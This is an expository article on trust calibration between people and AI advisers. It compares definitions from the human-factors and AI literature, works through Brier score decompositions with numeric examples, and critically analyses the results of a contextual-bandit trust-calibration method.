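# Trust calibration: matching trust in another agent's opinions to its capabilities, and what perfect calibration would mean

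## What trust calibration is and how its sources define it

Trust calibration is the process of adjusting how much one agent trusts another's opinions to match how capable the other is. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in robotics and human-computer interaction now use it too, mostly for people who take advice from an AI system. Too much trust leads people to accept the system's mistakes, and too little leads them to reject good advice. Authors agree on these points, but they agree less about what exactly trust should match and what a perfectly calibrated person would be able to do.

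### The basic terms

A doctor and an AI system read the same scan for signs of a tumour. The system reports one, but the doctor is not sure she sees it, and she has to decide whether to order a biopsy. Researchers call the doctor the *trustor*, the agent that trusts or withholds trust, and the AI system the *trustee*. The system's diagnosis is an *opinion*, an answer or recommendation that precedes any decision. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) call the distinction between opinions and decisions the key insight of their framework. On their account, the doctor first judges the opinion and then acts, and calibration concerns how she judges it. People and machines can each be trustor or trustee. If hospital software weighed several doctors' readings against each other, the software would be the trustor and the doctors its trustees.

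*Trust* is harder to define. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, considers many definitions and treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. The doctor is uncertain because she cannot see the tissue itself, and a patient's health is at stake. *Reliance* is what she does, whether she follows the diagnosis or sets it aside. Lee and See keep the two apart because behaviour also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The doctor might follow a system she doubts because she has forty more scans to read before the evening.

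*Capability* is how well the trustee does the task, usually measured by the share of answers it gets right. Suppose the system is right on 90 of every 100 scans. If the doctor expects it to be right on 99, that is *overtrust*; if she expects 60, it is *undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust. *Misuse* and *disuse*, a distinction from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), are the corresponding errors in behaviour. The doctor misuses the system when she relies on it where she should not, for instance by ordering a biopsy on a false alarm she could have caught. She disuses it when she fails to rely on it where she should, for instance by sending home a patient whose tumour the system had found. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but Lee and See note that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

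Reverberi and colleagues (2022) tested a similar case in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 videos of real colonoscopies, first alone and then after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Henrique and Santos rescored 8,619 diagnoses from the study, adding a point for each correct one and subtracting a point for each wrong one. Their totals work out to about 80% correct for the doctors alone, 85% for the doctors with the AI's advice, and 87% for the AI. The advice helped, but the doctors would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time.

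By the same arithmetic, 1,320 of the final diagnoses were wrong, and in each the doctor had either followed a wrong opinion or gone against a right one. It is less clear whether each error was a fault of trust. If a system is nearly always right, few people would blame a doctor for following it on the one occasion when it fails, and much of the disagreement over perfect calibration is about such cases.

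### Where the term comes from

Psychologists applied the term "calibration" to probability judgements before anyone applied it to trust in machines. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the events she calls 80% likely happen. If only 60% happen, she is overconfident. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome refutes a forecast of 80%. The forecaster doesn't have to know which events will happen, and if she did, she would have no reason to call any of them 80% likely.

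A forecaster is calibrated when their confidence in their predictions matches how often those predictions come true. Trust calibration applies the same idea to confidence in another agent's answers. A doctor who expects a system to be right on 90 out of 100 scans has calibrated trust if the system is right that often.

Research on trust in machines first focused on operators of industrial plants, aircraft and ships. Sheridan argued in 1975, and again with Hennessy in 1984, that trust might mediate relationships between people and automation as it does relationships between people. Lee and See credit the idea of calibrated trust to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994), and define calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities".

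Parasuraman and Riley classify failures in the use of automation by what the operators did. Misuse is relying on automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that could help, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See connected this classification to research on trust. They argued that misuse and disuse depend partly on how well an operator's trust matches the machine's capability, and they drew this relation as a diagram with trust on one axis and capability on the other.

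In most of Lee and See's examples, the machine does the job and the operator decides whether to leave it on. They treat reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, and concede that this is a simplification. When an AI gives advice, the person still does the job and must decide whether to accept each answer. A ship's crew could ask whether the navigation system was good enough for the voyage, but a doctor whose AI advises her on scans has to ask both whether the system is good enough in general and whether it is right about this particular scan. This change in the typical case probably explains why recent authors write so much about individual recommendations, while older ones wrote about levels of trust.

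### The 2025 definition and the works behind it

Henrique and Santos describe trust calibration as a process in which agents adjust their "levels of trust in other agents' opinions with respect to their capabilities". They present this as a restatement of earlier definitions, citing four works.

The oldest of the four is *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, by de Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014). It concerns decision support that has grown too complex for its operators to verify, such as automation that manages missions for several unmanned vehicles. It proposes displays, called trust cues, that show the risk and uncertainty attached to the system's information. The design aims to ensure that the trustworthiness an operator perceives in a system "matches its actual trustworthiness, thus yielding calibrated trust".

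Glikson and Woolley's *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reviews empirical research. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2022), Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues worked with 41 medical practitioners to learn which kinds of explanation help when an AI makes a recommendation. They refer to a "process of trust calibration" to which an explanation may or may not contribute. *C-XAI*, a related framework for designers of AI explanations, counts over-trust and under-trust in an AI's recommendations as errors of trust calibration.

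The last of the four, *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), stays closest to the older literature. It defines trust calibration as the correspondence "between people's trust in the AI and the AI's actual capabilities", which is Lee and See's wording with "AI" in place of "automation" and "actual" added. It also keeps the links from over-trust to misuse and from under-trust to disuse, and adds that good decisions require people to calibrate their trust "on a case-by-case basis".

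Henrique and Santos broaden the definition. De Visser and colleagues in 2014 and Ma and colleagues in 2023 wrote about a person who trusts a system, while Henrique and Santos write about agents who trust other agents. Their definition covers the doctor's trust in her colleagues as well as in her software, and the software can also calibrate its trust in her. They also have the doctor decide whether to trust a particular diagnosis, rather than whether the system that produced it is trustworthy in general. They say explicitly that their method does not judge the agents themselves.

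*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, *International Journal of Social Robotics*, online 2019, print 2020) gives a fuller definition than any of these. It describes calibration as a loop in teams of people and robots that work together for months or years. A team member forms a view of how trustworthy a partner is, weighs the risks of the joint work, and takes up a *trust stance*, an attitude of trust or distrust towards that partner for a particular task or situation. The two then work together, and the difference between the behaviour she predicted and the behaviour she sees is the prediction error. Trust calibration means updating the stance by bringing perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness, "so that the prediction error is minimized". For example, a doctor who expected a system to make one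 mistake in 100 scans and has counted ten has a large prediction error, and should trust the system less.

De Visser and colleagues also count a gap between an agent's self-confidence and its actual trustworthiness as miscalibration. The definitions given by Lee and See, Ma and colleagues, and Henrique and Santos leave this out. The omission matters because someone can judge a system's ability correctly and still disuse it. Suppose the doctor is right on 80 scans in 100 by herself but believes she is right on 95. She may know that the system is right on 90 and still overrule it because she thinks she is better. Ma and colleagues' method does address this problem, by estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on the case at hand. In an experiment with 293 participants, they steered people towards whichever had the higher estimate.

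### Where the wordings differ

Some sources define trust calibration as a state and others as a process. Suppose a doctor expects all medical software to be right 90% of the time. Her trust in a scan reader is calibrated, by luck, as long as its accuracy is 90%. If an update lowers that to 80%, she overtrusts it. Lee and See define calibration as a state, as do Ma and colleagues, so by their definitions she was calibrated before the update but not after it. By de Visser and colleagues' 2019 account, she was never calibrating, because she does not learn from what she sees. Researchers can establish the state by measuring trust and capability once, but to detect the process they have to change the trustee's performance and see whether trust follows.

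"Calibrate" can also mean adjusting someone else's trust. Ma and colleagues write of calibrating humans to trust the AI or themselves, which they treat as the interface designer's job. In the 2019 model, the robot itself may explain or apologize to raise trust that is too low or reduce trust that is too high. Henrique and Santos doubt this last idea because they regard apologies, promises and warnings as subjective and hard to translate to recommender systems, which often work as black boxes.

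Sources disagree about what trust should match, because some treat "capability" and "trustworthiness" as synonyms and others don't. Lee and See label one axis of their diagram "automation capability" and add "trustworthiness" in brackets, and Ma and colleagues note that capability is also called reliability or trustworthiness. In the 2019 model, trustworthiness is broader than capability. A trustworthy partner has the ability to do the task, shows integrity, and is benevolent towards the rest of the team. Suppose the company behind the scan reader had tuned it to favour, in borderline cases, findings that call for the company's own follow-up test. It might still be right on 90 scans in 100, so a doctor who matches her trust to its capability would have nothing to correct. But if she matches her trust to its trustworthiness in the wider sense, learning about the tuning should lower her trust.

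Definitions of trust calibration also differ on which mental state should match the other agent's capabilities. Lee and See borrow a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Perceived trustworthiness, the term de Visser and colleagues used in 2014, is a belief, while Lee and See's trust is an attitude. In the 2019 model, the trust stance is an attitude, but trust itself is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. That definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), and Lee and See class it as an intention.

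Henrique and Santos define trust as behaviour, specifically observed reliance, because they say there is no definite measure of what goes on inside the agents. They are not entirely consistent, since their introduction, citing the same four works, describes calibration as reaching "appropriate expectations" about what agents can do, and an expectation is an attitude. Ma and colleagues also mix attitude and behaviour when they explain misuse as trusting the AI when one should not.

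Lee and See warned that researchers who treat trust as behaviour risk confusing its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. The overconfident doctor, for example, is calibrated if trust means her expectation about the system, but undertrusts it if trust means her reliance on it.

The definitions differ most on whether trust applies to the system overall or to each case. Suppose the system's 90 right answers in 100 include 78 of 80 clear scans but only 12 of 20 blurred ones. A doctor who expects 90 right answers in 100 satisfies Lee and See's definition, at least for the system as a whole. Ma and colleagues would also want her to know how much less reliable the system is on blurred scans, and to compare its odds on each kind of scan with her own. If she can read 14 of the 20 blurred scans correctly unaided, she should rely on her own reading there. She will still follow the system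 on the two clear scans it gets wrong, and may overrule it on a blurred one it gets right. Ma and colleagues accept this, noting that an AI's confidence is only a likelihood, so a low-confidence prediction can be correct and a high-confidence one wrong.

Henrique and Santos set a stricter standard. In their example of a human with an AI adviser, perfectly calibrated trust means that the human "can tell when the AI is right or ...". The doctor would have to identify the two bad answers among the clear scans and the 12 good ones among the blurred scans. Accordingly, they measure miscalibration by adding up the reward the team lost by acting on wrong opinions.

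The claim about telling right from wrong seems to be their own addition, since they cite the four works for the definition but cite nothing for this claim. A match between perceived and actual trustworthiness doesn't imply it, and Ma and colleagues' remark about likelihoods counts against it. The design of the study by Naiseh and colleagues is closer to the claim. According to a summary from King's College London, the study examined how explanations raised or lowered trust when the AI's recommendation was correct and when it was incorrect. But a researcher can hope to see trust rise with correct recommendations and fall with incorrect ones, over many cases, without supposing that a calibrated clinician always knows whether a given recommendation is correct.

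A doctor can be 90% sure of a diagnosis, but she must either order the biopsy or not. If trust means this kind of reliance, it seems natural to match it to whether the system's answer on each scan is right. Henrique and Santos assess each opinion without regard to how accurate its source has been. It is then hard to see how "capabilities" fit the definition, because a capability belongs to the system and becomes apparent over many scans.

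## Matching the level of trust to the level of capability

Lee and See avoid this difficulty because they compare trust and capability over the long run. For them, a doctor is calibrated if her level of trust equals the system's level of capability, regardless of how the system does on the next scan. This is the oldest view of perfect calibration, and later authors still rely on it. For example, the review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* defines calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement and credits the definition to Lee and See.

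### The diagram and the case for it

Lee and See's diagram plots the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical one. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal line, where the two are equal. Overtrust lies above the line and undertrust below it. A scan reader that is right 90 times in 100 stays at the same point on the horizontal axis whatever doctors expect of it, so a doctor who expects 99 correct readings is slightly above the line and one who expects 60 is far below it.

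The axes have no units, so they don't show how to compare trust with capability. Capability is usually measured as the share of answers that are right, but people often report trust as a rating on a questionnaire, and it isn't obvious whether a rating of 5 out of 7 matches 80% accuracy. The comparison is exact only if trust is a probability, the chance a person gives that the system's answer is right. Lee and See have a broader attitude in mind, although one of the definitions they quote ties trust to subjective probability.

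The best argument for matching trust to capability starts from why people need trust. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. A doctor who could check every diagnosis against the tissue would not need to trust the software. A sensible standard for trust therefore has to be one that a doctor can meet without such checks. She can match her trust to the software's track record without knowing which of its next hundred answers will be wrong.

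Lee and See also accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. By this standard, the 1,320 wrong diagnoses in the colonoscopy data do not by themselves show that any endoscopist was miscalibrated.

Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and more trust is an improvement only for people below the diagonal, who trust a system less than its capability warrants. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 publications, applied the same principle. It excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust was appropriate without knowing how good the system was.

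Some researchers still study calibration without knowing how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did not measure the system's performance, so it reports "self-assessed" calibration, the users' own judgement that their trust matches that performance. Users who trust the system too much would presumably give the same answer as calibrated users.

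One criticism is that there may be no right amount of trust to match. *Between map and maze*, a review of writing on trust in healthcare AI, found that 11 of 82 publications mention overtrust or undertrust, and it argues that both terms imply a universal standard for how much people should trust AI systems. A hospital can compute such a standard for a system that reads scans if biopsies later confirm or refute its findings. The criticism is stronger where nobody can measure how often the system is right.

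### Resolution and specificity

A doctor's trust can match the capability of one system and be far off for another. *Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a hospital tries out three systems that read scans, which are right on 60, 75 and 95 scans in 100, and a doctor trusts them at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. She ranks them correctly and is exactly right about the middle one. But from the worst system to the best, her trust rises by 6 points while capability rises by 35, so she overtrusts the worst by 12 points and undertrusts the best by 17. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

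In several studies that Lee and See review, some people's trust changed substantially when capability changed, while other people's changed very little. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting. In one experiment that supports this (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993), people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the others. It is odd that the more complacent people were more watchful, and Lee and See say only that the explanation deserves further study.

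*Functional specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system. Suppose a program is good at finding lesions but poor at estimating their size. A doctor with high functional specificity trusts its findings more than its measurements, instead of trusting both equally as a doctor with low specificity would. Experiments by Lee and Moray (1992) and by Muir and Moray (1996) show that operators can make such distinctions, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and See add that specificity depends on what information operators see and what they are trying to do, so a doctor who sees only one accuracy figure for the whole program may have little chance of knowing which job it does better.

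*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation. *Trust in automated vehicles* gives the example of drivers who prepare to take over because they expect a takeover request soon, though they may have been right to trust the car a minute earlier.

Trust usually lags behind changes in capability. Lee and See report that a fault's effect on trust follows an exponential curve, with the largest effect immediate and the rest spread over time. An equation of this type explained 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. Its time constant measures how quickly trust catches up with capability. As a simplified example, suppose a system's accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and a user's trust starts at 0.9 and closes half of the remaining gap every ten answers. Her trust is 0.75 after ten answers and 0.675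 after twenty. She overtrusts the system the whole time, even though she is learning from what she sees.

However, adjusting trust faster isn't always better. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that were at first 75% or 90% reliable. The aids' reliability then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without any alert, so people had to infer the drop from the errors. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% makes about 15 errors in the next 100 answers instead of 10. But an aid that is still 90% reliable will make 15 or more about 7% of the time by chance. Someone whose trust drops at the first run of errors will often be reacting to chance.

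### How calibration differs from overtrust and undertrust

Calibrated trust is neither too high (overtrust) nor too low (undertrust). If researchers report only that people were miscalibrated by 10 points, a designer doesn't know whether to show those people the system's failures or its successes, and the wrong choice would make the miscalibration worse.

Each error can also perpetuate itself. An operator who distrusts a machine switches it off and then has little chance to see it perform well. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a machine improves. An operator who trusts a machine highly may monitor it less, so she can miss occasional faults and her trust can keep growing. Distrust should be less self-perpetuating for a doctor with an AI adviser, because she sees its diagnosis even when she overrules it, though she still has to find out afterwards who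 was right.

Overtrust and undertrust can cancel out in an average. Suppose a scan reader gets 90 out of 100 scans right. If five doctors expect it to get 99 right and five expect 81, their average expectation is 90, but none of them is calibrated. The same thing can happen within one person who trusts a system too much on some questions and too little on others.

### One AI and its users

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 of a familiar kind and 40 unfamiliar. It gets 54 of the familiar questions right (90%) and 26 of the unfamiliar ones (65%), for a total of 80. A person answering alone does worse on the familiar questions, getting 42 right (70%), but better on the unfamiliar ones, getting 30 right (75%), for a total of 72. When she can see the AI's answers, she follows the AI wherever her trust in it exceeds 0.75 and otherwise gives her own answer.

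User A trusts the AI at 0.8 throughout, which equals its overall capability, so she is calibrated to the system as a whole. Since 0.8 is above 0.75, she follows every answer and scores 80. That is better than 72, but the AI would have scored the same without her.

User B trusts the AI at 0.9 on familiar questions and at 0.65 on unfamiliar ones. She follows it on the familiar questions, which gives her 54, and relies on herself for the rest, which gives her 30. Her total is 84, more than either she or the AI could manage alone. Lee and See cite earlier work for the claim that appropriate trust can produce such a gain, and here it comes entirely from what User B knows about the two kinds of question. (A User C who always knew whether the AI was right, as Henrique and Santos would require, would score 100.)

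User D trusts the AI at 0.7 on familiar questions and 0.95 on unfamiliar ones, when she should trust it more on the familiar ones. Perhaps she does this because she feels more confident about familiar questions. She therefore answers the familiar questions herself and gets 42, then follows the AI on the unfamiliar ones and gets 26. Her total of 68 is lower than if she had never seen the AI's answers.

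User D's trust also averages 0.8. She undertrusts the AI by 0.2 on 60 questions and overtrusts it by 0.3 on 40, so the errors cancel. If researchers asked her how many of the 100 answers she expected to be right, she could say 80, and they would record her as perfectly calibrated.

### Scoring trust as if it were a forecast

Trust expressed as a probability is a forecast that the AI's answer will be right, so the methods for grading weather forecasters apply to it. The usual grade is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. If a user trusts an answer at 0.9, her squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Over the 100 questions, User A scores 0.160, User B 0.145 and User D 0.205.

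Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain two ways of splitting this score into parts. The better known, from Murphy (1973), is

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the parts, one groups the questions by the user's level of trust. Calibration error is the squared gap between the trust in a group and the AI's share of right answers in that group, averaged over all the questions. Resolution is the squared gap between the group's share of right answers and the AI's overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160, and no user can change it. (Merkle and Hartman sum over both possible outcomes, which would double every figure.)

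User A has only one group, and her trust matches it, so her calibration error is zero. Her resolution is also zero because there is no second group to distinguish from the first. User B's trust matches both of her groups, so her calibration error is also zero. Her resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.015. User D's calibration error is 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.90)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.65)² = 0.060.

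| User | Trust, familiar | Trust, unfamiliar | Questions right | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 84 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.145 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.95 | 68 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.205 |

User D has the same resolution as User B because resolution depends only on how her trust sorts the questions. She separates the familiar questions from the unfamiliar ones as cleanly as User B does, and attaching the numbers the wrong way round doesn't change the sum. *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking forecasts, states more generally that a system of forecasts has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another, even if the forecasts are wrong.

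*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives calibration error and resolution by comparing the forecast someone issued, the same forecast after recalibration, and a reference forecast that always gives the overall rate. The three users match these forecasts. User D's trust levels are the issued forecast. Recalibrating them means replacing each level with the AI's actual record at that level, so 0.7 becomes 0.9 and 0.95 becomes 0.65. The results are the same as User B's trust levels. The drop in score, from 0.205 to 0.145, is User D's calibration error. User A gives the reference forecast, and the difference between User A's score and User B's is the resolution.

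So User D knows something that User A doesn't. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix a forecaster's calibration but cannot improve resolution. A colleague who saw User D's record could tell her to reverse her trust, and she would then score 84. He could find no such correction in User A's record. The correction is easier for a weather office, which can adjust its figures by a rule, than for User D, who has to give up a belief about where the AI is strong.

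"Resolution" also means different things in the two literatures. Lee and See use it for how much trust changes as capability changes. Suppose a user's trust is 0.82 on familiar questions and 0.77 on unfamiliar ones. Her trust barely changes, so they would call her resolution poor. Because both values exceed 0.75, she follows the AI on every question and scores 80. In Murphy's formula, her resolution is the full 0.015 because she too sorts the questions perfectly, and the narrow range of her trust counts as a calibration error of about 0.010.

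The other split that Merkle and Hartman explain, from Yates (1982), fits Lee and See's meaning better. It includes the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is positive when trust is higher where the AI does better. The covariance is +0.015 for User B, +0.003 for the user with the narrow range, zero for User A and −0.015 for User D. Yates's split also includes "calibration-in-the-large", the squared difference between the average forecast and the average outcome. This term is zero, the best possible value, for all of these users, and Merkle and Hartman remark that it is often close to zero. Matching the average is therefore a weak test, and a study that used no other test could judge User D's trust to be well calibrated.

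A user can misjudge how much to trust an AI without doing worse at the task. A user who trusted the AI at 0.99 on every question would be badly overtrusting, with a Brier score of 0.196, but she would still score 80 because she would do exactly what User A does. Errors in trust affect her answers only when they move her past the threshold at which she would act differently. This may help explain a result in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015). Participants worked with an aid whose reliability went through 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% in successive blocks, and their calibration had little association with how well they did the task or how many of the aid's failures they caught.

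### How fine the match should be

Lee and See advise designers to evaluate trust by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration, and say that resolution and specificity matter most when a system's performance depends heavily on context. The AI in the example is such a system, because its capability changes with the kind of question. Lee and See would count this under temporal specificity, a term they also use for changes of situation. User A's trust lacks specificity, but people can learn some of it. Lee and See cite a study by Masalonis (2000) in which training made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate to aids whose reliability varied with the situation.

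They don't specify how finely a person should divide the situations. Finer divisions could match trust more closely to capability, but they leave less evidence of what the capability is. User B's view of the AI on unfamiliar questions rests on 40 answers, of which 26 were right. That record is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 50% and 80%, so she can't be sure that her own rate of 75% is better. If she split the 40 questions into four topics of ten each, a high score on one topic might mean that the AI is excellent at it, or it might be luck. If every question were its own category, the AI's capability on each would be either 1 or 0, and only User C could match her trust to that.

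## Knowing in each case whether the AI is right

Only User C could meet Henrique and Santos's standard for perfect calibration. For them, calibrated trust means "anticipating when the opinions of the agents should be trusted or not". In their example, a person makes a series of decisions with an AI adviser and gradually learns in which circumstances to trust it. Once her calibration is perfect, she follows all of the AI's good answers and none of its bad ones.

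The ideal is attractive because people make decisions one at a time. If an AI reads 90 scans in 100 correctly, a doctor's knowledge of that figure does not help a patient whose scan is among the other ten. A doctor who matches her trust to the AI's record expects those ten errors but still accepts them, while one with perfect *discrimination*, the ability to tell right opinions from wrong ones case by case, avoids all ten.

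Henrique and Santos also want a standard that researchers can compute. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the way researchers measure trust calibration often limits what they can conclude about attempts to improve it. Henrique and Santos therefore use only decisions and their outcomes, with reliance as a proxy for trust.

### The trust calibration distance

The measure starts with opinions. A person and an AI each give one on the same case, and the team then settles on an answer. (Where the AI only advises, the team's answer is the person's final answer.) Acting on it brings a reward, for instance one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Every case also has an optimal answer, the one that would have brought the largest reward. Over a series of decisions, let G be the sum of these largest rewards and g the sum of the rewards the team obtained. The *trust calibration distance*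 is then

T = G − g

Henrique and Santos interpret T as the reward lost through miscalibrated trust. With each of the 100 questions worth one point, T is 32 for User D, 20 for User A, 16 for User B and 0 for User C.

T is measured in units of reward, so its size depends on how researchers score an answer. In the colonoscopy data, a correct diagnosis gains a point and a wrong one loses a point. Each error therefore lowers the total by two points, and the doctors' 1,320 wrong final diagnoses give a T of 2,640. If wrong answers had scored zero, T would have been 1,320 for the same decisions.

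Henrique and Santos acknowledge that nobody can compute T until the outcomes are known. To help with a decision that hasn't been made yet, they use a contextual bandit to estimate the optimal answer.

### How a contextual bandit marks opinions

A bandit, in this sense, is a program that learns from rewards which of several options to choose. The name comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A gambler who faces a row of them can find out which pays best only by playing. A *contextual* bandit also receives information about the circumstances before each choice, because the best option may depend on them.

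Here the options are the possible answers, such as yes and no. The information is the facts of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the answer the team has chosen but not yet acted on. The program picks an answer, receives the resulting reward, and adjusts.

Henrique and Santos tried three such programs. The first, LinUCB, gives each possible answer a score,

score = θ·x + √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

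and picks the answer with the highest one. In this formula, x is the list of numbers that describes the circumstances, θ is a set of weights the program has learned for that answer, and A is a running record of the circumstances in which it has tried the answer before. The first term is the reward it expects. The second is a bonus for inexperience, which is large when the circumstances are unfamiliar, so the program sometimes tries an uncertain answer to find out what it pays. The other two programs predict the best answer with a decision tree and with a small neural network.

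The program then compares each opinion with its own pick. If the AI reports a tumour but the doctor and the program don't, the program marks the doctor's opinion as trustworthy and the AI's as untrustworthy. If the doctor and the AI both report a tumour but the program doesn't, it marks both opinions as untrustworthy. On questions with more than two possible answers, the program can offer its own answer when it rejects every opinion.

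The program answers the question itself and marks the others by whether they agree with its answer, so it never works out how good the AI is.

### Results on three sets of old data

Henrique and Santos tested the method on records from three earlier experiments. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 1,169 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants read 22 facts about the pair, gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In the first of three experiments, the groups differed in how often the AI agreed with most people's view.

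In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would violate the terms of release. Answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the Update group, people always saw the AI's estimate after giving their own. In the Learned group, a second program showed them the AI's estimate only when it predicted that seeing it would help. In the Omniscient group, the program used the true outcome to show the AI's estimate exactly when it was closer to the truth than the person's. Henrique and Santos awarded 100 points minus the gap between the answer and the outcome, counting a violation as 100 and no violation as 0. The third dataset, by Reverberi and colleagues, is on colonoscopies.

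The table shows the program that did best on each dataset: LinUCB for dating, the decision tree for bail, and the neural network for colonoscopies. Henrique and Santos ran each program 100 times, with the cases in a different order each time, and averaged the results.

| Data | Answers | T, AI alone | T, people with AI | T, best bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating, high agreement | 2,400 | 720 | 863 | 137 |
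| Dating, medium agreement | 3,390 | 1,017 | 1,215 | 120 |
| Dating, low agreement | 3,240 | 972 | 1,186 | 143 |
| Bail, Update | 11,000 | 436,440 | 464,660 | 355,300 |
| Bail, Learned | 4,031 | 164,130 | 171,340 | 139,300 |
| Bail, Omniscient | 3,940 | 158,650 | 180,030 | 141,200 |
| Colonoscopies | 8,619 | 2,316 | 2,640 | 761 |

Henrique and Santos report that rewards rose by 10 to 38%, which roughly matches the best program's gain of 7 to 38% over the AI alone. Compared with people who had the AI's advice, the best program gained 14 to 51%. However, on each dataset, at least one program did worse than the people in at least some groups, and no program was best on all three datasets. Henrique and Santos advise anyone who uses the method to try several programs on earlier data first.

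None of the people in these experiments saw the program's marks. In his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, Henrique (2026) then tested the indicator with 500 participants, some of whom could see it as they decided. Participants performed significantly better when the indicator was available, though Henrique also warns of risks when people build such signals into their decisions. The improvement shows that the signal was useful, but not that anyone became better at telling good advice from bad, since people can gain just as much by copying the program.

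### What the programs learned

T falls most in the dating data, by 84 to 90%, but the fall may have little to do with trust. Everyone in Lu and Yin's first experiment judged the same 30 cases. The high-agreement group had 80 people, so the program was given each case 80 times, and more than 120 times in some groups of the second experiment. It received a reward after every answer, and on a yes-or-no question the reward reveals the right answer whichever one the program picked. The program could therefore have learned the answers to the 30 cases without learning anything about when to trust the AI.

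With 22 facts per case, LinUCB has enough weights to fit almost any set of answers to 30 cases, even though it doesn't store cases one by one. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, each person judged only 22 cases, which makes an exact fit easier, and LinUCB was right at least 98% of the time, compared with 94 to 96% in the first experiment. In the bail data, which has 300 defendants and only seven facts about each, it earned 66% of the possible reward in the Update group, although the average defendant came up 37 times. We would expect this if LinUCB succeeded on the dating data by learning the answers to particular cases.

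The participants had no such opportunity, because they saw each case once and never found out whether a particular answer was right. The AI had no natural strengths for them to discover either, because Lu and Yin scripted its answers to be right on exactly 70% of the cases. A fairer comparison would give people feedback too, as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) did in three of its six conditions on a similar dating task. It would also test the program on couples that were new to it.

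The data from Lu and Yin's second experiment may also contain an error. Henrique and Santos find it remarkable that people with the AI's advice outscored the AI in all four groups. In their figures, the AI was right on 17 of 30 cases in every group, but Lu and Yin made it right on 80% of the first 20 cases for two of the groups. If it was also right on seven of the last ten, as in the first experiment, its score in those two groups should be 23 of 30, well above that of the people it advised.

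The decision tree, which came first on the bail data, probably learned nothing from it. In the Update group, it earned exactly 744,700 points in each of its 100 runs, whatever the order of the cases. Its totals for the other groups were also fixed and in round hundreds. A program that always answered 0% would get totals like these, with 100 points for each defendant who kept to the terms and none for the rest. The decision tree came last on the dating data, where it scored exactly 12 out of 30 or 8 out of 22 in every group, which fits a program that always answered no.

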